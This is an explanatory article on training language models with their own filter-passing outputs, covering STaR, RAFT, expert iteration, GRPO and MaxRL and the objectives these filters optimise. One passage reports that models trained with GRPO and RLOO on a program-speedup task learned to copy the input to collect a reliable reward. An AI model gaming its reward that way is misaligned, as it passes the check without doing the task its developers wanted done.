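# Training on outputs that pass a filter: how surviving selection differs from maximising reward

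## How does training by filtering work?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An output, such as an answer, an essay or a program, is produced by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. In training by filtering, developers improve a model with its own outputs. They sample many outputs, discard those that fail a check, and train the model to produce text like the rest. The method is also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning or expert iteration, among other names, and developers often combine it with other kinds of training.

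The procedure resembles selective breeding in that outputs vary, some survive the filter, and the next version of the model produces outputs more like the survivors. This raises the questions of how far the comparison with natural selection holds and whether a model trained this way could come to aim at surviving the filter rather than at a high score. Both answers depend on mechanical details that the short description leaves out.

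### Policy, reward and reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and feedback, a policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. A language model is itself a policy that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Given "What is 7 × 8?", it might put 0.8 on "56" and spread the remaining 0.2 over other strings. A reward is the number or pass/fail mark that a grader gives an output. The grader can be a program with an answer key, a person, or a reward model (a second neural network that predicts human judgements). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that language-model training usually gives one reward to the whole output, whereas classical reinforcement learning often gives a reward at each step. With one reward per output, a long solution with a mistake in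 the middle and a correct last line gets a single mark.

Reinforcement is a change in a model's weights, its internal numerical settings, that makes an output, or whatever produced it, more likely. Fine-tuning, the further training of a model already pre-trained on a huge body of text, is one way to make this change. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with finished outputs, and each training step adjusts the weights to make every token of the supplied output a little more probable given the tokens before it. This calculation doesn't include a reward. Supervised fine-tuning reinforces whatever text it receives, so unwanted outputs have to be filtered out before training.

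REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each output's update by that output's reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, instead weights each update by how the answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same question. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model answers one question sixteen times, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the sixteen are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73. If fifteen are correct, each gets only +0.26, though its reward is the same. If all sixteen are correct, none is reinforced. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots, describes masking such groups out of training because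 they don't show which answer is better.

Every output that passes the filter trains the model with equal weight, and rejected outputs do not train it at all. When the filter keeps only the highest-scoring answer, an answer with a reward of 0.9 has no effect on training if another scored 0.95. If the filter instead accepts any answer that meets a fixed standard, one that barely passes gets the same weight as a perfect one.

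### STaR

The methods share a loop: sample outputs from a model, check them, discard those that fail, fine-tune the model on the rest, and repeat. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), is an early version for language models. Models answer hard questions better when they write out their reasoning first, but collections of written-out reasoning are expensive to produce, while collections of questions with bare answers are plentiful. The team wanted to use the questions and answers to generate the reasoning. Starting from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they ran each round as follows.

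1. The prompt shows the model a few worked examples, usually ten, and then a new question. The model writes a rationale (its reasoning) and an answer. It gets one attempt per question and always takes the most probable next token.
2. A program compares the answer with the key and keeps the rationale if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the right answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. If this one arrives at the right answer, the program keeps it too, but deletes the hint from the stored prompt.
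4. The team fine-tunes the original GPT-J on everything kept in steps 2 and 3.
5. The newly fine-tuned model goes back to step 1, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalisation. Without it the loop stalls, because questions that the model always fails add nothing to the training set, so the model gets no help with them. One of their sample prompts asks where you put your grapes just before checking out and marks "grocery cart" as correct, leaving the model only to write the reasoning that leads there. The hint is then removed, so the stored example looks as though the model solved the question unaided. Rationalisation departs from ordinary filtering, which can reinforce only what the policy already produces for a prompt, by reinforcing text that the policy produced for a different and easier prompt.

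Step 4 also matters because only text passes from one round to the next. The team trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on each round's survivors and used the previous round's model only to write the next batch. They did this to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples at the expense of general skill.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, a GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly scored 60.0%. STaR scored 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model about thirty times larger. Rationalisation raised the share of training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it brought only another 0.5% of the training questions into use, and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Its effect was largest on addition, where a single round with hints raised accuracy on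 two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. In all these tasks the filter checks only the final answer, so a rationale that reaches the right answer by chance also survives.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RAFT

Later work changed nearly every part of the loop. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a single round and far more samples, and called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding some draws so that the rest follow one that is harder to sample. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then had each model write 100 solutions to every training question. A program discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. From the rest, it kept one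 solution for each distinct list of equations, so that repeats of the same working counted only once. The team added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned each original pre-trained model on the combined set.

Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when the team pooled survivors from several models. The largest model, with 33 billion parameters, did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). On average, 88.7 of its 100 attempts per question were correct, but they contained only 2.78 distinct solutions. The 7-billion model got 53.3 right and produced 5.25 distinct solutions. Leaving the duplicates in gave about the same accuracy as removing them, which suggests that the gains came from the variety of the survivors rather than their number.

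A request such as "help me write to my landlord" has no answer key, so Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning), filtered with a reward model that they had trained on pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. For each prompt, the model writes K responses, the reward model scores them, and the team keeps only the highest-scoring one. They then fine-tune the model on the kept responses and repeat the process until the reward stops rising. Each round starts from the previous round's model rather than the original.

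RAFT also compares each response only with others to the same prompt. Dong and colleagues stress that it selects by rank and ignores the absolute size of the reward. Multiplying every score by ten or adding five to all of them would leave the same winners, whereas either change would alter the updates under REINFORCE. To stop the model drifting too far from where it began, they optionally subtract a penalty from each reward before ranking. The penalty is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability when training started. This penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A response that has become much more probable then needs a higher reward to win.

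### Expert iteration

Expert iteration is the oldest of these names and came from research on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The system had an apprentice and an expert. The apprentice was a neural network that chose moves without looking ahead. The expert was a Monte Carlo tree search, a program that simulates many continuations from the current position (10,000 per move in their experiments) and spends more simulations on the moves that are turning out well.

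The apprentice plays games against itself to generate positions, the expert searches each position for a better move, and a new apprentice trains to imitate the expert. The new apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger and gives the next apprentice better moves to imitate. Search guided by a network won 97% of its games against the same search without the network. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the game-playing program AlphaZero used tree search in the same role. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi.

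What exactly should the apprentice imitate? The simple target is the one move that the expert chose. Anthony and colleagues proposed the whole distribution of the search's effort, the share of simulations that went through each move. Suppose that of 10,000 simulations 5,500 went through move A, 4,300 through move B and 200 through the rest. The chosen-move target is A with probability 1. The distribution target is 0.55 on A, 0.43 on B and 0.02 on everything else. The training loss at a position *s* is then

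−Σₐ [n(s,a) / n(s)] · log π(a | s),

where n(s,a) counts the simulations through move *a*, n(s) is their total, and π is the apprentice's policy. An apprentice that prefers B pays heavily under the first target and lightly under the second, as it should, since the search found the two moves almost equally good. Networks with the two targets predicted the expert's chosen move about equally well (errors of 47.0% and 47.7%), yet the one with the distribution target was stronger by 50 points, give or take 13, on the Elo scale that chess players use for ratings.

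Language-model papers often use the name "expert iteration" more loosely, for repeated rounds of best-of-n (sample *n* outputs for a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one) followed by fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues cite expert iteration as an inspiration and compare their answer check to the expert's feedback, but note that their "expert" stays fixed. Tree search assigns a number to every legal move, whereas best-of-n supplies only the winning text and no record of how close the runner-up came, which makes it the counterpart of the chosen-move target. Search can also find moves that the apprentice would almost never have played, while best-of-n can only pick from the outputs the policy sampled.

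### What different filters keep

Suppose a prompt asks for a short program, the model writes eight, and a suite of 20 tests scores each one. A threshold filter keeps every program that meets a fixed standard, here passing at least 15 tests. Best-of-eight compares the programs with each other and keeps the highest-scoring one, and a top-*k* rule likewise keeps the best *k*. The table also includes a filter that uses a second language model as the grader. This model reads the programs without running them and tries to apply the 15-test standard, but wrongly keeps one program and wrongly rejects another. The last column gives the weights that GRPO would put on the same eight programs, with the share of tests passed as the reward.

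| Program | Tests passed | Threshold of 15 | Best-of-eight | Fallible grader | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | keep | keep | keep | +1.4 |
| B | 18 | keep | discard | discard (error) | +1.1 |
| C | 15 | keep | discard | keep | +0.7 |
| D | 12 | discard | discard | discard | +0.2 |
| E | 9 | discard | discard | discard | −0.2 |
| F | 6 | discard | discard | keep (error) | −0.7 |
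| G | 3 | discard | discard | discard | −1.1 |
| H | 0 | discard | discard | discard | −1.6 |

The threshold and the relative cut respond differently to a prompt's difficulty. If the best of eight programs passes only 9 tests, the threshold keeps nothing and the prompt drops out of training, while best-of-eight keeps that program. If all eight pass every test, the threshold keeps all of them, and best-of-eight has to break the tie by some other rule. Best-of-n therefore always keeps one output per prompt, while the number that survive a threshold depends on the pass rate, the probability that an output sampled for that prompt passes the filter.

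A relative cut can also apply across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best five answers overall gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, which has the weakest answers. Selecting across the whole pool raises the average quality of the training set but drops the prompts on which the model does worst.

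A grader's errors can cause problems under either rule, and they do the most damage where good outputs are rare. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. If three outputs in eight are good, about 16% of the survivors are bad, but if only one in twenty is good, about 68% are bad.

In practice, filters often apply several rules in sequence. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes a weather-reporting system whose filter first requires an output to earn full marks from an automatic checker and to have called the required tool. This threshold alone passed 31.7% of the outputs from a 4-billion-parameter model and 55.0% of those from a 27-billion-parameter model. The filter then keeps at most two outputs per question, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. *EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) filters the outputs of a web-search agent.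 Its reward averages a mark for format and a judge model's mark for correctness, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and an output must earn both marks to pass the cut-off of 0.7. The filter then keeps the passing output with the most tool calls for each question, and of those, the 2,000 with the most tool calls overall. Both systems choose among passing outputs by criteria other than correctness, and the criterion in *EvolveSearch* favours longer work.

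### Where filtering sits in current pipelines

Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference training, and names OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the systems that relied on it. When those systems were built, developers used the filter mainly to bring chatbots closer to human preferences. In reports from 2025 and 2026, developers more often use it alongside large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

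DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages: a small amount of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, filtering and fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the filter kept only correct responses and produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added some 200,000 examples of other kinds. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model, rather than the model from the previous stage, on this mixture. The intermediate model generated training text, as each round's model did in STaR.

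Tencent followed the same plan for its robot model. It restarted from the pre-trained model because, it said, continuing from the reinforcement-learning policy would have carried over that policy's narrow range of outputs. The generator wrote four reasoning traces for each query. The filter selected traces with a reward above a task-specific threshold, a good mark from a language model for the quality of the reasoning, and preferably the same final answer as the other traces. About a million examples passed. Tencent ran the cycle once and found that enough.

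Zhang and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on filtered outputs. They filtered the outputs that reinforcement learning had already generated, sixteen per question, and fine-tuned the same base model each time on those that passed, to give the next stage of reinforcement learning a better start. After three rounds, their agent averaged 76.2% on the kinds of question in its training data, against 73.8% for reinforcement learning alone. On other question sets, it averaged 53.7% against 53.2%.

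Several groups use filtering to merge specialists into one model. For *MintAct* (2026), an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, the developers trained one specialist per domain by reinforcement learning, had a vision-language model judge the specialists' attempts, and fine-tuned a single model on the successful ones. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merger for a recommendation system, after a stage of GRPO in which the model tended to lose useful behaviours between updates. Filtering can also come before reinforcement learning, to reduce malformed actions early in training. *T²PO* (2026) reports that one pass of filtered training was an effective start, but that too much of it degraded the base model's reasoning and hampered the reinforcement learning that followed.

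The outputs that pass the filter can come from a model other than the one being trained. In *VSearcher* (2026), "rejection sampling" means keeping 1,301 successful trajectories from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking and fine-tuning other models on them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, largely on trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The developers first used every trajectory, right or wrong. In the last phase, as the training steps shrank, they replayed only the correct ones.

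A rival method, on-policy distillation, has meanwhile taken over part of the merging. A student model writes outputs and trains to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. No outputs have to be discarded, and the teacher supplies a whole distribution, much as tree search did for Hex. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that finish training by distilling from several specialist teachers in this way, but adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about it. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation as the standard paradigm.

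## What does a pass/fail filter push up?

Fine-tuning on survivors doesn't use a reward, but it moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward if the outputs are sampled from the current model. Differences then come from details such as how developers average the survivors and how many outputs they sample for each prompt.

### The gradient of the pass rate

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy answers a given prompt with output y. The pass rate, t, is the sum of π(y) over every output that passes. Raising t requires its gradient ∇t, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases t fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), the gradient is

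∇t = Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y), with the sum running over the outputs that pass.

Nobody can list all the passing outputs of a language model. But the sum is also an average over the policy's own outputs, in which each passing output contributes ∇log π(y) and each failing one contributes zero, so a sample gives an estimate of it. If the model writes M outputs and K of them pass, the estimate is

(K/M) · [the average of ∇log π(y) over the K survivors].

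This is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The part in brackets is the supervised fine-tuning update on the outputs that passed. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives the same derivation and the same factor, the pass rate. If two outputs in eight pass, REINFORCE takes a step a quarter as long as the fine-tuning step, in the same direction.

Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the equality holds only while the outputs come from the current policy. After one step the policy has changed, but the training set still contains the old policy's survivors. Further steps on that set no longer follow the gradient of the current pass rate. They move the model towards a fixed target, the old policy with its failures removed. On this account, REINFORCE is the special case of filtering in which developers draw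 new outputs after every step. Pipelines like STaR take many steps on each batch of survivors, so the equality describes only the start of a round. Russo counts this reuse as an advantage, because generating and checking outputs often takes far more resources than extra training steps.

### Averaging the survivors within each prompt

Training covers many prompts, and K/M varies between them, so leaving it out changes how much each prompt counts. Davis and Recht (2025) worked out the consequence in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Suppose a developer averages the survivors' updates separately for each prompt and then averages across prompts. A passing output y appears among the survivors with probability π(y)/t, so their average update estimates ∇t/t, which is the gradient of log t. Averaging over survivors within each prompt is therefore approximately gradient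 ascent on the logarithm of the pass rate, whereas REINFORCE does gradient ascent on the pass rate itself.

If an easy prompt has a pass rate of 0.9 and a hard one has a pass rate of 0.1, raising either rate by 0.01 adds the same amount to the sum of the pass rates, so the two gains count equally under REINFORCE. The natural log of the pass rate rises by 0.011 on the easy prompt and by 0.095 on the hard one, almost nine times as much. The ratio approaches nine as the gains shrink, because the slope of log t is 1/t.

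If the questions are an exam and the model gets one attempt at each, the sum of the pass rates is the expected number of correct answers. The product of the pass rates is the probability of a perfect paper, and the sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of that probability. In this example, the probability starts at 0.09. One more percentage point on the easy question raises it to 0.091, and one more on the hard question raises it to 0.099.

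The effect of a training step also depends on how easily the weights can change each pass rate. Suppose that a single adjustable number sets a prompt's pass rate, t, through a logistic curve. The gradient of t with respect to that number, which REINFORCE follows, is t(1−t). This is 0.09 for both the easy prompt, with a pass rate of 0.9, and the hard one, with a pass rate of 0.1. The gradient of log t is 1−t, which is 0.1 for the easy prompt and 0.9 for the hard one. At a pass rate of 0.001, the gradient of t falls to about 0.001, while the gradient of log t stays close to 1. A prompt that the model nearly always fails therefore has almost no effect on training under REINFORCE, however much room it has to improve. Davis and Recht show that GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate, which has equal slopes at 0.1 and 0.9.

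### Why the number of samples changes the objective

If all M outputs for a prompt fail, there is nothing to average, and the prompt drops out of that batch. The chance of at least one survivor is 1−(1−t)^M, and multiplying this by the slope of the logarithm gives the slope that training follows on average:

(1 − (1−t)^M) / t.

With eight samples and a pass rate of 0.01, this is about 7.7, compared with 100 for the pure logarithm. About 92% of such prompts have no surviving sample.

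| Pass rate | REINFORCE | Survivor average, M = 8 | Survivor average, M = 64 | Logarithm | Prompts with no survivor, M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 7.97 | 62.0 | 1,000 | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.73 | 47.4 | 100 | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.70 | 9.99 | 10 | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | under 0.1% |

The slope never exceeds M, and at M = 1 it equals REINFORCE's. With eight samples, the hard prompt in the example therefore counts about five times as much as the easy one, rather than nine times.

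*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, a training method built on this estimator. When developers average over survivors, drawing more samples changes the objective, whereas under REINFORCE it only makes the estimate of a fixed gradient less noisy. With M samples, the objective is pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@M/M, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Expected reward is the first term alone.

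Davis and Recht note that developers can get the exact logarithm by sampling each prompt until a fixed number of outputs have passed. At a pass rate of 0.01, each passing output takes a hundred samples on average. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that needs less sampling. The method divides a fixed number of samples unevenly between prompts, according to each prompt's pass rate and gradient size. On mathematics problems, it converged two to four times as fast as dividing the samples evenly.

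### Pooling the survivors restores REINFORCE

Suppose instead that developers pool all the survivors and fine-tune on them with equal weight. A prompt supplies tM survivors on average, and each contributes ∇t/t on average, so the t cancels and the prompt's total contribution is M∇t. This is REINFORCE's direction again. Russo proves in general that the pooled fine-tuning gradient equals the REINFORCE gradient divided by the overall pass rate.

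With 100 outputs for each of the two prompts, the easy one produces about 90 survivors and the hard one about 10. Pooling the survivors gives the easy prompt 90% of the training weight, while averaging within prompts gives it 50%. Even with the same outputs, grader and survivors, the objective depends on whether the code divides each prompt's total by the number of samples or by the number of survivors, a choice an engineer might make without noticing.

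Yao and colleagues treat the tilt towards easy prompts as a bias to correct. It is a bias if the goal is to maximise the average logarithm of the pass rate, but it is exactly the weighting REINFORCE uses to maximise the average pass rate itself.

Capping the number of survivors kept per prompt gives a result between averaging and pooling. A cap of one, with the survivor chosen at random, gives the same average update as averaging over all survivors. The weather system Zephyrus-R1 keeps at most two per question. With a cap of two, eight samples per prompt and a random choice among survivors, a small gain on the hard prompt counts about 3.4 times as much as one on the easy prompt, compared with 5.1 times under averaging and 1 under pooling. Removing duplicates in rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a similar effect, since easy questions tend to produce many copies of the same solution.

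The choice between pooling survivors and weighting prompts equally also affects how much weight the grader's mistakes get in training. Suppose 90% of the model's outputs are good on the easy prompt and 10% on the hard one, and the earlier grader passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Bad outputs then make up about 1% of the easy prompt's survivors and half of the hard prompt's. They carry 10% of the training weight when survivors are pooled, but about 26% when each prompt counts equally, because equal weighting gives more weight to the hard prompt, where more of the survivors are false passes.

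### The maximum-likelihood reading

Tajwar and colleagues also offer a reason to prefer the logarithm. Supervised learning usually chooses the weights that make the observed data most probable, a principle called maximum likelihood. In a set of questions with known answers, the data are the answers. The model reaches an answer by way of reasoning that nobody recorded, so the probability it gives to the right answer is the total probability of all the reasoning that ends there, which is the pass rate. The log-likelihood of the data is then the sum of the logarithms of the pass rates. Expanded as a series,

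log t = −(1−t) − (1−t)²/2 − (1−t)³/3 − …,

and the first term is the pass rate minus 1. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on expected reward climbs a first-order approximation of the likelihood, and that people use it because they can't differentiate through the sampling step.

On the same reading, filtering is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data with a hidden part. The procedure alternates between inferring the hidden part from the current model and refitting the model to the result. Yao and colleagues treat the reasoning as the hidden part. Sampling many attempts and discarding those with a wrong answer draws reasoning from the right distribution, and fine-tuning on the rest is the refit. They criticise STaR for not sampling its attempts.

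Davis and Recht reject the general claim, arguing that the log objective has no natural reading as maximum likelihood unless a prompt has only one correct answer. The two positions are closer than they sound. The likelihood reading fits an arithmetic problem, which has one right answer and many routes to it. A request for a program that passes a set of tests has many right answers, and the only thing observed is the verdict "pass". The logarithm of the pass rate is still the log-likelihood of that verdict, but nobody collected a data set of verdicts that the model ought to fit. Even where the likelihood reading fits, it doesn't settle which objective a developer should choose. For a developer who will judge a model by its average accuracy on one attempt, the objective is the pass rate.

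### What a threshold discards

When the grader gives a score, a threshold filter uses it only to decide which outputs pass. With a cut-off of 0.5, training treats outputs that score 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss with a curve that plots the share of outputs scoring above each threshold between 0 and 1. The area under the curve is the average score, but a threshold filter responds only to the curve's height at one point. For example, a policy that always scores 0.51 passes a cut-off of 0.5 every time. A policy that scores 0.99 half the time and 0.49 the other half averages 0.74 but passes only half the time, so the filter ranks the first policy higher despite its lower average.

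The team measured this drawback on a task in which a network draws a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the area where the drawn box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The team trained some networks with MaxRL on a pass/fail mark, with a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.75. They trained others on the full score with their own method, TailRL, which maximises the logarithm of the pass rate averaged over all thresholds. Both methods use a logarithm, but they differ in the information in the reward. The table gives the approximate share of photographs on which each network's box met each of three standards of overlap.

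| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass/fail at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Full score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each pass/fail network performed well up to its own cut-off and worse above it. Drawing more samples did not close the gap, because the reward did not contain the information needed to do well above the cut-off.

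A filter can keep the graded objective by passing each output at random, with probability equal to its score, as Russo describes. An output scoring 0.99 then survives 99% of the time, and one scoring 0.51 survives 51% of the time. The pass rate equals the average score, and everything that holds for a pass/fail reward holds for the graded one.

The random filter favours options with higher average scores, but only weakly, and a hard threshold sometimes raises the average score more. In Russo's example, a policy chooses evenly among 100 options. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with scores that bunch near 0 and 1, and one averages 0.9 with little spread. One round of random filtering raises the good option's share of choices from 1% to 1.8%. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to about 3%, because the good option passes 92% of the time and a typical other option only 30%. At a threshold of 0.98,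 the good option passes about 5% of the time and a typical other option about 9%, so the filter favours options with lower averages and more variable scores.

### When the shared optimum is out of reach

Davis and Recht suggest that the differences between the pass/fail objectives may not matter much, because the pass rate, its logarithm and GRPO's arcsine all increase together. On a single prompt, maximising any of them is the same problem, and on many prompts, a policy that always passes on every prompt maximises all of them. They compare the choice among these objectives to the choice between two standard losses for training a classifier, neither of which is best in general, and see no reason to prefer any transformation to the plain pass rate. A later paper, *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), supports this view by proving that repeated training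 on successes reaches an optimal policy on a broad class of decision problems.

The argument assumes a model flexible enough to pass everything and training long enough to get there. Suppose the model is too small, and its best possible pass rates on the two prompts are either 0.95 and 0.10 or 0.85 and 0.18. REINFORCE favours the first pair, which has the higher average (0.525 against 0.515). The logarithm favours the second, which has the higher chance of passing both prompts (0.153 against 0.095). More training does not remove this difference, because the two objectives trade off the prompts differently.

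Even when a model has capacity to spare, many different policies reach the shared optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a model that always repeats one correct answer has the same expected reward as one that spreads its probability over every correct answer. Developers often penalise KL divergence from the starting model, which in principle breaks the tie in favour of the starting model's own mix of passing outputs. Dymetman argues that this fails when the model cannot represent that mix. In a toy case with five possible outputs, three of which pass, one policy passes 93% of the time and closely matches the ideal mix, while another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. The second policy scores higher once the penalty is weak enough.

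The two objectives give different results in experiments with limited training. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 for the right label. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from the low initial pass rate, while MaxRL with enough samples closely tracked ordinary supervised training. They also trained a small language model on a million mazes. RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each output with the average of the others, did worse with 128 samples per maze than MaxRL did with 4. Their code gives failed outputs a small negative weight to reduce noise, so these results are better evidence about the logarithmic objective than about pure filtering.

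The starting pass rate decides how much this matters. Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied it on a similar maze task, from about 1% down to 0.01%. TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed much alike at about 1%, but GRPO and RLOO no longer learned reliably at about 0.01%. Those two methods also got stuck when they kept the full score, in an experiment where a model rewrote slow programs. The reward was the speed-up, or zero if the program broke. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. Under GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the input, which reliably gives a reward of about 1. After training with TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts per program averaged a 7.7-fold speed-up. Always writing the fastest correct program is the optimum for all three methods, but only TailRL moved towards it within the training budget.

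The logarithm is not always the best choice. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, places REINFORCE and MaxRL on a continuous scale and asks which point on it gives the most improvement for a step of fixed length. The answer depends on how developers measure success, how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and how noisy the updates are. When one output in eight passes, REINFORCE multiplies that survivor's update by 1/8, the point halfway along the scale multiplies it by about 0.39, and MaxRL multiplies it by 1, which also gives full weight to the survivor's accidental features.

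The length of training can change which objective comes out ahead. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on the GSM8K word problems for 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes, when they were ahead of MaxRL. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and finished higher, so a developer who stopped at 10 would have chosen GRPO or RLOO instead.

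## Where does repeated filtering end up?

Pipelines such as STaR filter and retrain several times, and the direction of one training step doesn't determine where the model ends up. The simplest case is exact learning, an idealisation in which developers draw unlimited samples and the model reproduces the distribution of its training set perfectly.

### A fixed threshold finishes in one round

In Dymetman's toy case, the starting model produces the five possible outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three pass, so the pass rate is 0.5. Among the survivors, the three passing outputs have shares of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A model that learns exactly will produce them at those rates and never produce the other two. In general, one round turns the starting policy π₀ into

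π₁(y) = π₀(y) / t if y passes, and 0 if it fails,

where t is the pass rate. Probability theory calls this conditioning: π₁ is the distribution of the starting model's outputs, given that they pass. Every passing output gains by the same factor, here 2, so the second output is still 2.2 times as likely as the first. Another round with the same filter changes nothing, because no output fails any more.

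Of all the policies that always pass, the starting model conditioned on passing has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence is −log t, where t is the starting model's pass rate. This is 0.69 nats at a pass rate of 0.5 and 4.6 nats at 0.01. Repeated filtering with a perfect threshold therefore makes the smallest change that removes every failure, and further rounds change nothing.

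Real runs instead improve over several rounds and then level off. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the limited number of survivors. Their upper bound on the shortfall from perfect accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of survivors. With 10,000 questions and one attempt at each, a pass rate of 0.1 leaves 1,000 survivors. If training on them raises the pass rate to 0.4, the next round has 4,000 survivors, and the bound halves. Better models get more training data, but the gains run out because survivors can never outnumber questions. The guarantee of steady improvement also holds only for starting models in a middle range, because a very weak model produces too few survivors to learn from and a strong one has little room to improve.

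### Graded rewards and noisy filters keep going

The filter in the previous section passes each output with a probability equal to its score. Repeating it keeps changing the distribution of outputs after the first round, because an output that scores 0.9 is always more likely to pass than one that scores 0.6.

The same calculation covers any filter with noise in it. A test suite may time out on some runs, or a judge model may give the same essay different marks on different days. Write q(y) for the probability that output y passes when the filter checks it. In one round, the fraction of samples that are y and also pass is π₀(y)·q(y). Dividing by the overall pass rate gives the share of y among the survivors, and exact learning makes that the new policy. The next round multiplies by q(y) again. The overall pass rate divides every output's share alike, so it has no effect on the ratios between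 them, and after k rounds

πₖ(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · q(y)ᵏ.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and the first passes the filter with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. Each round multiplies the ratio of the first answer's frequency to the second's by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

| Rounds | Share of the 0.9 answer | Share of the 0.6 answer | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.750 |
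| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.780 |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 0.808 |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0.865 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.895 |

The filter only passes or fails each answer, but over many rounds it acts as a graded reward based on the answer's probability of passing, q. In this calculation, answers with the same q keep their starting proportions relative to each other, though with finite samples their shares drift at random.

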